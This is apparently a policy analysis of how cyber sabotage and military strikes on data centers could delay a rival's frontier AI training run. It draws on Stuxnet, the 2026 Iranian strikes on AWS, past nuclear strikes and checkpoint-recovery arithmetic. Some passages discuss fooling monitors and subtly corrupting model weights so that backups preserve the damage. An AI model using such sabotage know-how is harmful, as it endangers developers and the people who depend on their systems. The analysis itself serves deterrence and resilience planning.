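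Estimates of Stuxnet's effect differ partly because the larger ones depend on how fast Iran would have expanded without the sabotage, which nobody can observe, while sceptics look at what the plant produced. Centrifuges of this type also broke often, so some of the machines Iran replaced may have failed without Stuxnet.

Stuxnet supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that sabotage can be concealed. It also exposes a weakness in MIRI's reply, because close monitoring doesn't help if the attacker controls what the monitors display. Unlike the operators at Natanz, however, AI developers can copy a partly trained model to a separate computer and test it there, so a saboteur would have to falsify the results of those tests as well.

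The Stuxnet case is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a training run. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of a cluster's 100,000 chips on day 80 of a 90-day run, the rest could finish the last ten days' work in a little over eleven days, plus the time needed to reorganise the cluster. Stuxnet also targeted a plant that would operate for years, whereas the rival in the example has 35 days. The rival's tools would have to be ready beforehand and work on widely used chips and software.

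MIRI adds that AI hardware varies and belongs to different organisations, so operators could probably spot an attack and switch off the power before it reached most of the hardware. This is a good argument about a country's whole AI industry, but it applies less well to the example run, where all 100,000 chips are of one type and a single flaw might affect them all.

### Isolation and insiders

The control systems at Natanz had no direct connection to the internet. Stuxnet apparently got in on portable drives that someone carried into the plant, perhaps without knowing what was on them. This isolation made the attack harder and slower but didn't prevent it.

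Cutting a training cluster off from outside networks would stop a hacker from working inside it remotely and adjusting the attack based on the results. It would also make the weights harder to steal. But the cluster would still need chips, software and large amounts of data from outside, any of which could arrive already compromised. It would probably also need power from a grid that hackers might reach. Isolation also wouldn't stop a disloyal employee who is allowed to change the training code.

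RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes sites meant to protect models from the most capable states, with a design that goes much further than ordinary isolation. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses links that physically carry data in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most sensitive components behave as intended. According to RAND, developers could build such sites now with proven technology, though it recommends detailed design and prototypes first.

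The design is for running a finished model (inference). It depends on limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND accepts that these make it unsuitable for general use. They would be especially awkward in training, when engineers keep changing the software and need daily access to faulty machines. The design is also meant to keep models secret and unaltered, not to keep them running, so a site that followed it perfectly could still lose its electricity.

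A developer could borrow some of these ideas for training, such as requiring two people to approve any code change. This would make sabotage by a single insider harder, but it would also slow down the engineers, and Hendrycks expects racing companies to avoid that kind of delay.

### Hackers with AI

Since Stuxnet, AI systems have become good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tests this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through. In spring 2026, a frontier model completed one of the institute's simulated takeovers of a corporate network for the first time.

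AI would probably help a saboteur most by saving time. A system that can find flaws and write the code to exploit them might do in weeks what took Stuxnet's makers much longer, which would matter a great deal to a rival with 35 days. But the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and taking over an office network is a much easier task to define than quietly making a model worse. The attacker would still need a way into an isolated cluster and detailed knowledge of a project that its owner was hiding.

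The defender can use the same AI abilities to search its own code for flaws and watch for intruders. A developer near the frontier may have a better model for this than any attacker, because it can use its newest systems before releasing them. But it has to fix or guard every important flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Which side gains more will depend partly on how quickly the developer repairs the flaws its AI finds, and shutting down a cluster for repairs would delay its own work in the middle of a race.

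## What physical strikes on data centers and nuclear sites have achieved

A rival that doubts its hackers can keep the example cluster down may turn to drones, missiles or bombs. Until 2026, there was little evidence of what these would do to a large commercial data center. On 1 March of that year, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck the Gulf facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

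The AWS strikes show how well individual data centers recover over months. The closest comparison for the effect on a whole programme over years is air strikes on nuclear sites, where the attackers also wanted to stop a rival from finishing something dangerous.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with their own power, cooling and network. If one zone fails, the others should keep a customer's services running. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three zones, and drones hit facilities in two of them. In Bahrain, a drone came down near a facility and one zone lost power.

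Amazon first reported only that "objects" had struck a UAE data center and started a fire, in a notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters then shut off the power, including the backup generators. Amazon later reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from the firefighting, so some of the harm came from the emergency response.

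The system could not handle losing two zones at once. Several large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that engineers tried to restore some services through software alone, while other services had to wait for repairs. In early April, a second zone in Bahrain failed after another reported Iranian strike, and the whole region went offline.

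On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore customer data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company had "exhausted every option" to recover the Bahrain data. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment, but gave no completion date and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) described both regions the same way in late October, when Bahrain had been offline for more than six months.

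Many customers resumed operations much sooner. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that most had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Most of those in Bahrain had moved before the second zone failed, about a month after the first strike. The customers who permanently lost data were those who had kept their only copy in the affected data centers.

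### Reported strikes in Tehran, Dubai and Bahrain

The evidence for several other strikes is weaker. On 11 March, a missile hit a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays military salaries. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) claims, based on information the outlet received, that the missile destroyed a digital security center. w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) cites media reports that the target was the bank's data center. But in IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), an Iranian military spokesman calls the building a bank branch. Online banking was down that day, but the outage had begun the day before and also affected another bank, so the missile can't have been the only cause.

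A strike on 5 April hit a target more closely tied to AI, Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) cites a report by Iran's Fars News Agency that the strike hit the data center behind the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services. The university's president recorded a video at the damaged site. Both accounts are Iranian, and neither establishes how long the platform was down or whether anyone was training a model there. In August a CNN report, republished as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), counted at least five data centers that Iran and the United States had attacked, one of them in Iran.

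China Daily (2026) reports that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, said on 2 April that it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Dubai government's media office called the claim false.

The best-documented of the later attacks took place in Bahrain in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. On 21 July the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there. Nobody could confirm this at the time, but Bloomberg later compared Iranian photographs with images from a European satellite and found damage at two sites, in Zallaq and Askar. ICT Business reports that the Askar site belongs to the telecoms company Batelco and hosts AWS equipment. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on the Askar site on 18 and 21 July, and one on the Zallaq site on 24 July.

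Clubic ran the headline *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* ("According to satellite images, Iran did destroy Amazon's data centers"), but the analyst it cites said the images did not show the extent of the damage. CNN described the damage at one facility as extensive. Amazon declined to comment. So Iran almost certainly hit both sites, but whether it destroyed either is unconfirmed. The July strikes can't have caused the Bahrain outage, which began in April, though they may have ruined equipment that Amazon still hoped to save.

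### What carries over to AI training

A training cluster would probably be just as vulnerable to the kind of damage AWS suffered, because it needs the same power and cooling and water would harm its chips too. In Bahrain, a near miss was enough to cut the power. A single training run would also be harder to move than the work of a cloud provider's customers, who can spread thousands of separate jobs over spare machines in other countries. The example run needs 100,000 chips that work together, and few owners have that many idle.

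The largest AI campuses would be harder to disable completely. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* gives the planned size of Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI and others, as 10 square miles and 5 gigawatts, more than 30 times the power of the example cluster. A few drones might wreck one building there and leave the others running. If half the chips in the example survived the attack on day 80 and still had power, they could finish the last 10 days' work in 20 days, plus time to reorganise the cluster.

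Amazon's slow recovery is also weak evidence of how fast a determined government could repair a data center. Amazon's engineers were working in a war zone, Iran attacked again, and customers were leaving on the company's advice. A government that believed its survival depended on one training run would presumably accept more danger and expense, but it might have less access to replacement parts than Amazon.

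*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that Iran struck data centers to impose economic costs, send a message to supporters of the American military, and disrupt daily life. The paper says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings hosted American or Israeli military work. This mattered little for Iran's purposes because it was not trying to stop a particular computation, but an attacker who wants to stop one training run has to find the right building.

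The attacks also failed to halt the growth of computing in the region. Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite higher insurance costs and some delays, according to analysts quoted by EnterpriseAM. Oracle is adding data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but one of its executives said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the company is reluctant to reveal all their locations. The UAE is considering spreading its planned campus across the country and putting some of it underground.

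The threat may still have discouraged some investment. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to use a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by September, more than a year after the announcement. The delay may have other causes. Companies can build elsewhere if the Gulf becomes too dangerous, but a government with a secret national project may not have that option.

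### How long a cluster takes to replace

Reconstitution means resuming a run on repaired, replacement or reserve hardware. Its speed depends mostly on whether the developer already has a suitable building, enough power and enough chips. A developer that has all three at another site might need only weeks to clear other work off the machines, as in the 30-day assumption used earlier.

The fastest large project on record suggests how quickly a cluster can be built in an empty building. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days by its own account. The example run uses the same number of chips. But xAI had already arranged to buy its chips, and it brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time.

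Building a new site takes much longer, somewhat under two years according to Epoch AI. The table applies these times to the example, with the attack on day 80 and a new site taking about 21 months to build.

| How the developer replaces the cluster | Computing resumes after | Run finishes if the latest checkpoint survives | Run finishes if no checkpoint survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over 100,000 existing chips | 30 days | Day 120 | Day 200 |
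| Refits an empty building, with chips already secured | 122 days | Day 212 | Day 292 |
| Builds a new site | 640 days | Day 730 | Day 810 |

Replacing power equipment could lengthen these times further. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, estimated that American buyers of large power transformers waited an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. Builders of new data centers can finish sooner because they order transformers long before they need them. A developer whose transformers burned would have to use spares, buy someone else's place in the queue or generate power on site, as xAI did. The long wait makes electrical equipment an attractive target, but only if the developer has no second site with power.

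Some developers can replace chips more easily than others. The example cluster would hold about half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Its chips would cost $3 billion, roughly five days of Amazon's planned $220 billion in capital spending for 2026. But the owner needs access to a seller. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes an American rule that lets the UAE's two main AI computing companies buy advanced chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, unless they become American companies or Washington decides otherwise. Washington could slow a country's recovery by blocking sales. A covert developer would also have to make a second huge purchase while its rivals were looking for one.

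The longest delays in the table probably overstate how long a developer would be set back, because AI research would continue during construction. If computing needs fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, about 15,000 chips could do the job of the original 100,000 after 21 months. A developer that had lost every checkpoint would be better off starting again on a smaller cluster than waiting for its new building.

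Even the 122-day delay in the middle row might let a rival that is only months behind catch up, but it would do little to help a state that fears losing control of AI, because years of research have not solved that problem.

### Preventive strikes on nuclear programmes

Air forces have attacked several nuclear programmes before the country had a bomb. The older attacks are useful cases because historians can see what happened in the years afterward.

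| Strike | Warning time | Damage | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | About five years from the reactor deal with France | Reactor destroyed before it started up | Disputed, from several years to none | Began a larger, secret programme |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | About six months from the decisive photographs | Reactor destroyed when nearly complete | Apparently permanent | Cleared the ruins and denied everything |
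| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran, June 2025 | Many years | Heavy damage, but enriched uranium unaccounted for | A few months to two years or more | Restricted inspections and kept digging tunnels |
| Iran, 2026 | Many years | Includes a reported strike on an unfinished power reactor | No reliable estimate | Retaliated across the Gulf |

All these attackers had more time than the 35 days in the example run. Israel's cabinet approved the Osirak raid in October 1980, more than seven months before it took place. Reactors and enrichment plants take years to build, and inspectors had seen or satellites had photographed most of these sites long before the attacks.

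### The dispute over Osirak

In the mid-1970s, France agreed to build a research reactor for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for weapons. In 1979, saboteurs widely believed to be Israeli damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980 with little effect. On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, and France never rebuilt it.

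For many years the raid was the standard example of a successful preventive strike. Supporters argue that without it Iraq would have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the United States might not have dared to intervene. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making that war easier.

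Some scholars think the raid made matters worse. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued, using new Iraqi sources, that it triggered a covert weapons programme. On her account, Iraq had been exploring its options but had not firmly decided to build a bomb. After the raid, it turned to enriching uranium in secret, which was slower and harder than using a reactor but had much stronger political support. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. According to an often-quoted estimate, the programme grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000.

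Critics of the raid also doubt that the reactor was much of a threat. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French staff and international inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing any attempt. Richard Betts, another political scientist, wrote in 2006 that destroying Osirak had not slowed Iraq's weapons programme and might have sped it up.

The main counter-evidence comes from captured Iraqi records, which the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki used in 2011 to show that Saddam had been thinking about the advantages of nuclear weapons against Israel since the late 1970s. If he would have pursued a bomb anyway, the raid may have closed off one route to it without creating his ambition. The dispute depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can observe. But it is well established that the programme grew after 1981, and the timing makes it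 hard to believe that the raid had nothing to do with it.

The later programme was also much harder to bomb. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty. The 1981 raid had also spared some highly enriched fuel that France had delivered, and in 1990 Iraq planned to use it in a rushed attempt at a bomb. A surviving checkpoint could be even more useful to an AI developer than that fuel was to Iraq. Iraq's defeat and the inspections that followed ended the programme, which air strikes alone had not done.

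### Al-Kibar as the clearest success

Israel's attack on Syria's al-Kibar reactor is the best example of a single strike that worked. American intelligence had noticed the building earlier but could not tell what it was for. In March 2007, Israel obtained photographs from inside it that showed a reactor much like one in North Korea. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

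American analysts were highly confident that the building held a reactor, but even with the photographs they had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the building and proposed diplomacy. Israel bombed it anyway and did not officially admit the attack until 2018.

There is no good evidence that Syria built another reactor. It had relied heavily on North Korean help and had apparently put its effort into one site, and a civil war began in 2011. An AI developer with one cluster of smuggled chips and no way to buy more would be in a similar position. The United States and China are different because each has several developers, a large stock of chips and many engineers who could repeat the work.

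### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's main nuclear facilities, whose locations were already known. Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordow since 2009, and IAEA inspectors had visited both. American bombers dropped very large bombs on the underground enrichment halls, and Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

Estimates of the delay varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. A Pentagon spokesman soon said one to two years, probably closer to two, while the CIA director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

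These estimates partly measure different things. Restarting a few centrifuges is much easier than rebuilding an industry, and making one crude bomb may not require the whole industry. The Pentagon and its critics also had political reasons to prefer a high or a low figure. The delay to a damaged AI project would be similarly ambiguous. The developer might soon be running its last good model on a small cluster, yet take a year to recover enough computing power for thousands of AI researchers.

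The most important uncertainty was what had happened to the uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the war began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify how much had survived or where it was. Satellite images from later in 2025 showed continued construction at a deep tunnel complex near Natanz. This suggests that the strikes had not persuaded Iran to give up, though it does not prove that they made Iran speed up, because the project began before the war.

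The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, little more than eight months after the first ceasefire. The new campaign targeted much more than the nuclear programme, beginning with command centers, air defences and missile sites. In July, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, an American missile struck the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which was still under construction. Damage to an unfinished power station would probably do little to delay a bomb. Trend's *Iran's IRGC reports strike on U.S. company's data center in Bahrain* quotes the IRGC as calling its attack on Amazon, two days later, a response to that strike.

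Inspectors had already lost track of the uranium stockpile before the 2026 strikes, so any estimate of the delay those strikes caused has to be made without reliable knowledge of it. Attackers of an AI project could face the same difficulty. If they bombed a data center that had been open to inspection, its government would probably expel the inspectors, leaving the attackers with fewer sources for finding the replacement cluster than they had for finding the first.

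## Whether checkpoints survive an attack

If the developer in the example can take over another 100,000 chips 30 days after the strike on day 80, it finishes training on day 120 with its latest checkpoint and on day 200 without one. The checkpoint would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. To cause the longer delay, an attacker has to destroy every copy of it as well as the cluster, and developers routinely make copies for reasons unrelated to war.

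### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint has to hold everything that training has changed so far, and most of that is optimizer state. Developers of large models mostly use an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent corrections and one of their squares. The two averages determine the size of the next correction.

*TierCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpoint storage, gives a total of 14 bytes per weight in a common setup: 2 for the short format that chips use for most calculations, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of the two averages. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would therefore take about 14 terabytes.

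Other sources give similar figures. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, assumes a 15-terabyte checkpoint for a model of that size, of which 13.2 terabytes are optimizer state. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes software that saves only 12 bytes per weight, because it can rebuild the short-format weights from the master copy. A checkpoint of a model with 167 billion weights took up about 2 terabytes, which matches that rate.

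*FastPersist* (2024) lists two smaller items: the run's place in the training data and the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments at each stage. Saving the place lets the resumed run continue without skipping or repeating examples. The checkpoint doesn't include the data itself, which has to survive somewhere else.

A network link that carries 100 gigabits a second could send the whole checkpoint to another city in about 19 minutes, if nothing else used the link:

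14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,120 seconds

The developer also doesn't need an identical cluster to use the checkpoint. The Olmo software can load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of chips from the one that saved it. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would fit in the memory of about 175 H100s, so a much smaller cluster could resume the run, though more slowly.

If the weights survive but the optimizer state doesn't, the developer can still run the model, but continuing the training is harder. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), resuming without the optimizer state can cause sudden jumps in error or erratic adjustments.

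### Why developers save so often

Large clusters often have hardware failures because they contain so many chips, even though each chip is quite reliable. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* assumes that an H100 fails once every 50,000 hours, or about once in six years.

Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 is still the standard public example of a training run recovering from frequent interruptions. It stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and automated systems handled the rest.

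A developer that saves rarely loses a lot of work at each failure, but one that saves constantly spends too much time saving. Let S be the time the run pauses to save, M the average time between failures and T the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share S/T of the running time. A failure happens on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The total share of time wasted is therefore about

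S/T + T/(2M)

Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × S × M)

*SPARe* (2026) credits this formula to Young and Daly. If each save paused a run like Llama 3 for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would be about 14 minutes, and the run would lose about 7 percent of its time to saving and repeating work. The 30 seconds is an assumption, but *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured pauses of 18 to 32 seconds on a cluster of 504 chips.

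Bigger clusters need to save checkpoints faster because they fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's production data that a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, rather than every half hour as simple extrapolation suggests. With a 30-second pause for each checkpoint, the formula would give an interval of about four minutes between checkpoints, and the run would waste nearly a quarter of its time.

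MLCommons suggests saving a checkpoint every 90 seconds at this scale, with a pause of no more than 4.4 seconds. A presentation by the storage industry association SNIA (2026) gives a target of every 30 to 40 seconds. These targets come from modeling, but fast storage exists. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that the Aurora supercomputer could save the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, in under 10 seconds.

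The formula also leaves out restart time, which on a very large cluster can matter more than the lost work. When Meta tried ordinary recovery on about 98,000 chips, restarting took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left as little as 8 minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time.

Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each with a complete copy of the model and optimizer state. If a chip fails, only its group restarts, copying the current state from a healthy group while the others keep training. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80 percent. Few developers can repeat a test on that scale. *FailBench* (2026), which compares several recovery methods on the same hardware, used 8 chips.

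### Where the copies are

Developers usually keep several copies of a checkpoint, because the fastest storage is also the easiest to lose. *TierCheck* uses three levels: the server's own memory, the memory of another server, and remote storage that keeps its contents without power. These levels are meant to protect against software faults, broken servers and broken racks, but an attack could do much more damage.

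| Where the copy is | Site loses power | Strike destroys the site | Hackers control the site's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory | Lost | Lost | Probably lost |
| Drives at the site | Survives | Probably lost | Probably lost |
| Online storage in another city | Survives | Survives | Lost if the same accounts can delete it |
| Disconnected drives in another city | Survives | Survives | Survives, but may be days old |

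Meta's design would do better against a limited strike than the first row suggests. It places its 10 to 20 groups in different nearby buildings, so a missile that wrecked one building would leave complete, current copies running in the others. If the whole campus lost power, all of these copies would disappear, and the developer would have to go back to the last copy in what Salpekar and colleagues call remote persistent storage. Their system writes to it every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

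"Remote" here could mean another room or another continent. Other evidence of ordinary practice also doesn't establish how far away copies are kept. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) analyses 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large commercial runs that used storage from Lockwood's employer, VAST Data. Lockwood infers that developers save often to drives inside the training servers and less often to storage shared by the whole cluster. One run, of a model with about 800 billion weights, sent a copy to the shared storage every 40 minutes, and each copy took 3.6 minutes to arrive. But the shared storage may be in the next hall, and Lockwood's records may not include copies that developers then sent elsewhere.

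*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a fast local copy of each checkpoint and a second copy in a shared file system or S3, Amazon's cloud storage. A cloud copy may be far enough away to survive an attack, but that depends on which data centers hold it, as some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf learned after the Iranian strikes.

Developers are known to copy checkpoints off the training servers. Sending a copy to another city would be cheap, but it is much less clear how many leading developers do so, how often, and whether someone who controlled the main cluster could also delete the distant copy. Companies have good reason not to publish this information, so an attacker would have to learn it by spying and would struggle to be sure it knew of every copy.

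The risk of theft gives developers a reason to keep fewer copies, since every extra storage site is another place to steal the weights from. RAND calls the weights the crown jewels of an AI company, because a thief who has them can use the model almost without restraint. A developer could encrypt the distant copy and keep the key somewhere else, but losing the key would then be as bad as losing the files.

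A covert developer might also avoid regular transfers to a second site, because they could help a spy find both sites. If it kept everything in one building, a strike there could destroy all the run's work. But it could also have someone carry a few drives out once a week. A project that costs billions of dollars and might be attacked would have good reason to take this precaution, though organisations do neglect their backups.

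### How long the run is delayed

Once the developer knows what has survived, it can estimate the delay:

delay = (work left + work lost) ÷ capacity left − work left + restart time

Here a day of work means the amount the original cluster did in a day, and capacity left is a fraction of that cluster's capacity. In the example, 10 days of work remain when the attack comes on day 80. Suppose the newest surviving copy is a day old and the developer has 25,000 chips in reserve, a quarter of the original number. The developer then has 11 days of work to do at a quarter of the speed, which takes 44 days instead of 10. The delay is 34 days, plus the time it takes to restart.

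The table gives the delay for other cases, again without restart time.

| Work lost | Full capacity left | Half left | A quarter left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | None | 10 days | 30 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 days | 34 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 24 days | 58 days |
| All 80 days | 80 days | 170 days | 350 days |

If an attack leaves a developer with a quarter of its chips, having any recent checkpoint saves it most of a year. Having one from the last minute rather than the day before saves only four more days. A daily copy kept in a safe place therefore helps a training run survive an attack far more than the rapid saving that engineers have worked hard on, which mainly protects against broken chips.

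Restart time is the least certain part of the formula. On the 504-chip cluster, loading a checkpoint took 33 minutes on average, but that was after ordinary failures on familiar machines. After an attack, the developer would have to clear other work off the reserve chips, adapt its software to them and check that nobody had tampered with its copy of the checkpoint. That could easily take days or weeks. If the developer has no reserve chips, it also has to buy and install new ones, and restart time soon exceeds everything else in the formula.

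The weaknesses that Hendrycks and Khoja see in AI projects include exposed data centers, fragile supply chains and lax security. The first two affect how much computing capacity survives an attack and how soon the developer can replace what was lost. Only lax security gives an attacker much chance of reaching checkpoints stored at other sites. Missile strikes alone destroy hardware and delay the project, but the training progress survives unless every copy of the checkpoints was within reach of the missiles.

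This is also why MIRI expects sabotage to delay a rival's progress but not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that an attacker can strike again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question.

In the example, suppose the rival finds the 25,000 reserve chips and destroys them 22 days after the run resumes. By then the developer has done half of the remaining 11 days' work. If it still sends a copy away every day, it loses at most a quarter of a day's work and has about six days' work left. But it has far fewer chips to do that work on, and the copies won't help if it runs out of chips. Repeated attacks could stop the run by exhausting the developer's hardware, but the rival would have to find a smaller cluster each time.

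### Corruption before the last clean copy

If the surviving checkpoints are already corrupted, the developer loses all the work done since the last clean copy. Covert sabotage can cause this without anyone breaking into distant storage, because a backup system copies a corrupted model just as it would a good one.

Suppose saboteurs begin to corrupt the example run on day 50, and the developer discovers this on day 80. Even with all its chips intact, the developer has to repeat 30 days of work, a delay nearly as long as the one caused by the strike that destroyed three quarters of its capacity. If a strike like that follows the sabotage, the developer has to do the remaining 40 days of work at a quarter of the original speed, and the delay grows to 150 days.

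This assumes that the developer still has a checkpoint from day 50. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving every five to ten minutes and keeping only the last three copies, which is enough to recover from a broken server but covers no more than half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues report that on a run with about 32,000 chips, engineers traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers to seven faulty servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, the corruption affected 32 weights out of 2 trillion. With only half an hour of checkpoints, the developer would have deleted its last clean copy long before the engineers found the cause.

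Keeping a longer history takes relatively little storage. One 14-terabyte checkpoint for each of the 90 days would total about 1.3 petabytes, and Meta had 240 petabytes of storage for the Llama 3 run. With 30 daily copies to search, engineers could find the last good one in about five tests by checking the middle copy and halving the range each time. This works only if the tests can detect the fault, which is doubtful if the saboteur chose a subtle one.

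A developer may not need to return to an earlier checkpoint. If it finds 32 bad weights, it might repair them and continue training, and some corruption does little harm to the finished model. The worst case for the developer is probably not knowing when the corruption began, because it might then discard weeks of good work that it no longer trusted.

### The value of a partly trained model

The delay formula assumes that the developer wants to finish the run as planned. After an attack, the developer might prefer to use the partly trained model it already has. By day 79, the example model works and has received 88 percent of its planned computation.

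A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually performs somewhat below its potential. Developers make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training so that they settle, and Meta reduced these adjustments to zero in the last stage of training Llama 3. But a developer can run this stage early, starting from the checkpoint. Suppose the stage would take two days on the original cluster and eight days on the 25,000 reserve chips. If the developer can restart at once, it will have a usable model on day 88, two days before the original run would have finished.

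That model would have had 81 days of computation instead of 90. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, and at that rate about five weeks of progress would make up for the missing 10 percent. This rough comparison suggests that the attack would only slightly reduce the model's quality. Losing the chips would hurt the developer more if it had planned to run thousands of copies of the model.

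The developer would still have to post-train the model to make it useful, which normally takes much less hardware than the main run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says large initial training runs are relatively easy to sabotage. It adds that if an existing model needs only a little post-training to gain dangerous abilities, other states might get very little warning and find the work very hard to prevent. A developer with a surviving late checkpoint would be in roughly that position.

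An early attack leaves the developer with much less. By the same rough measure, a checkpoint from day 20 is about 16 months of algorithmic progress behind the finished model. If an attack on day 21 left the developer with that checkpoint and a quarter of the chips, the run would finish 211 days later than planned. But in the example, the rival does not detect the run until day 45. Even if it attacked that day, without confirming anything, the developer could keep a checkpoint only about seven or eight months behind the planned model.

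## How hardened and distributed clusters resist attack

A developer with a surviving checkpoint still needs chips to resume the run. It can try to protect them by hardening the site that holds them, or by splitting the run among several sites so that an attacker has to hit most of the sites.

### Building underground

Hendrycks and colleagues think hardening is close to hopeless for the largest projects. They say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground, they write, could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also expect cooling problems and say that enlarging the site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult. They give no engineering evidence for these figures.

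Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, gives a lower estimate in Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. Hall thinks an underground data center would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and would cost about twice as much. That suggests building underground perhaps doubles construction time. But Hall sells bunkers, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data center. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a giant site that would take just under two years to build above ground would take five to nine years underground. No publicly known underground data center comes near a gigawatt, so neither estimate has really been tested.

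The cost of burying a cluster is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the price of a 10-gigawatt cluster at about $90 billion for the buildings and their equipment and $150 billion for the servers. If burial doubled the first figure, the total would rise from $240 billion to $330 billion, most of which the developer would spend even above ground. At Epoch AI's price of $12 million per megawatt, the example site would cost $1.8 billion to build. Burying it might add another $1.8 billion, which a government that expected an attack could afford.

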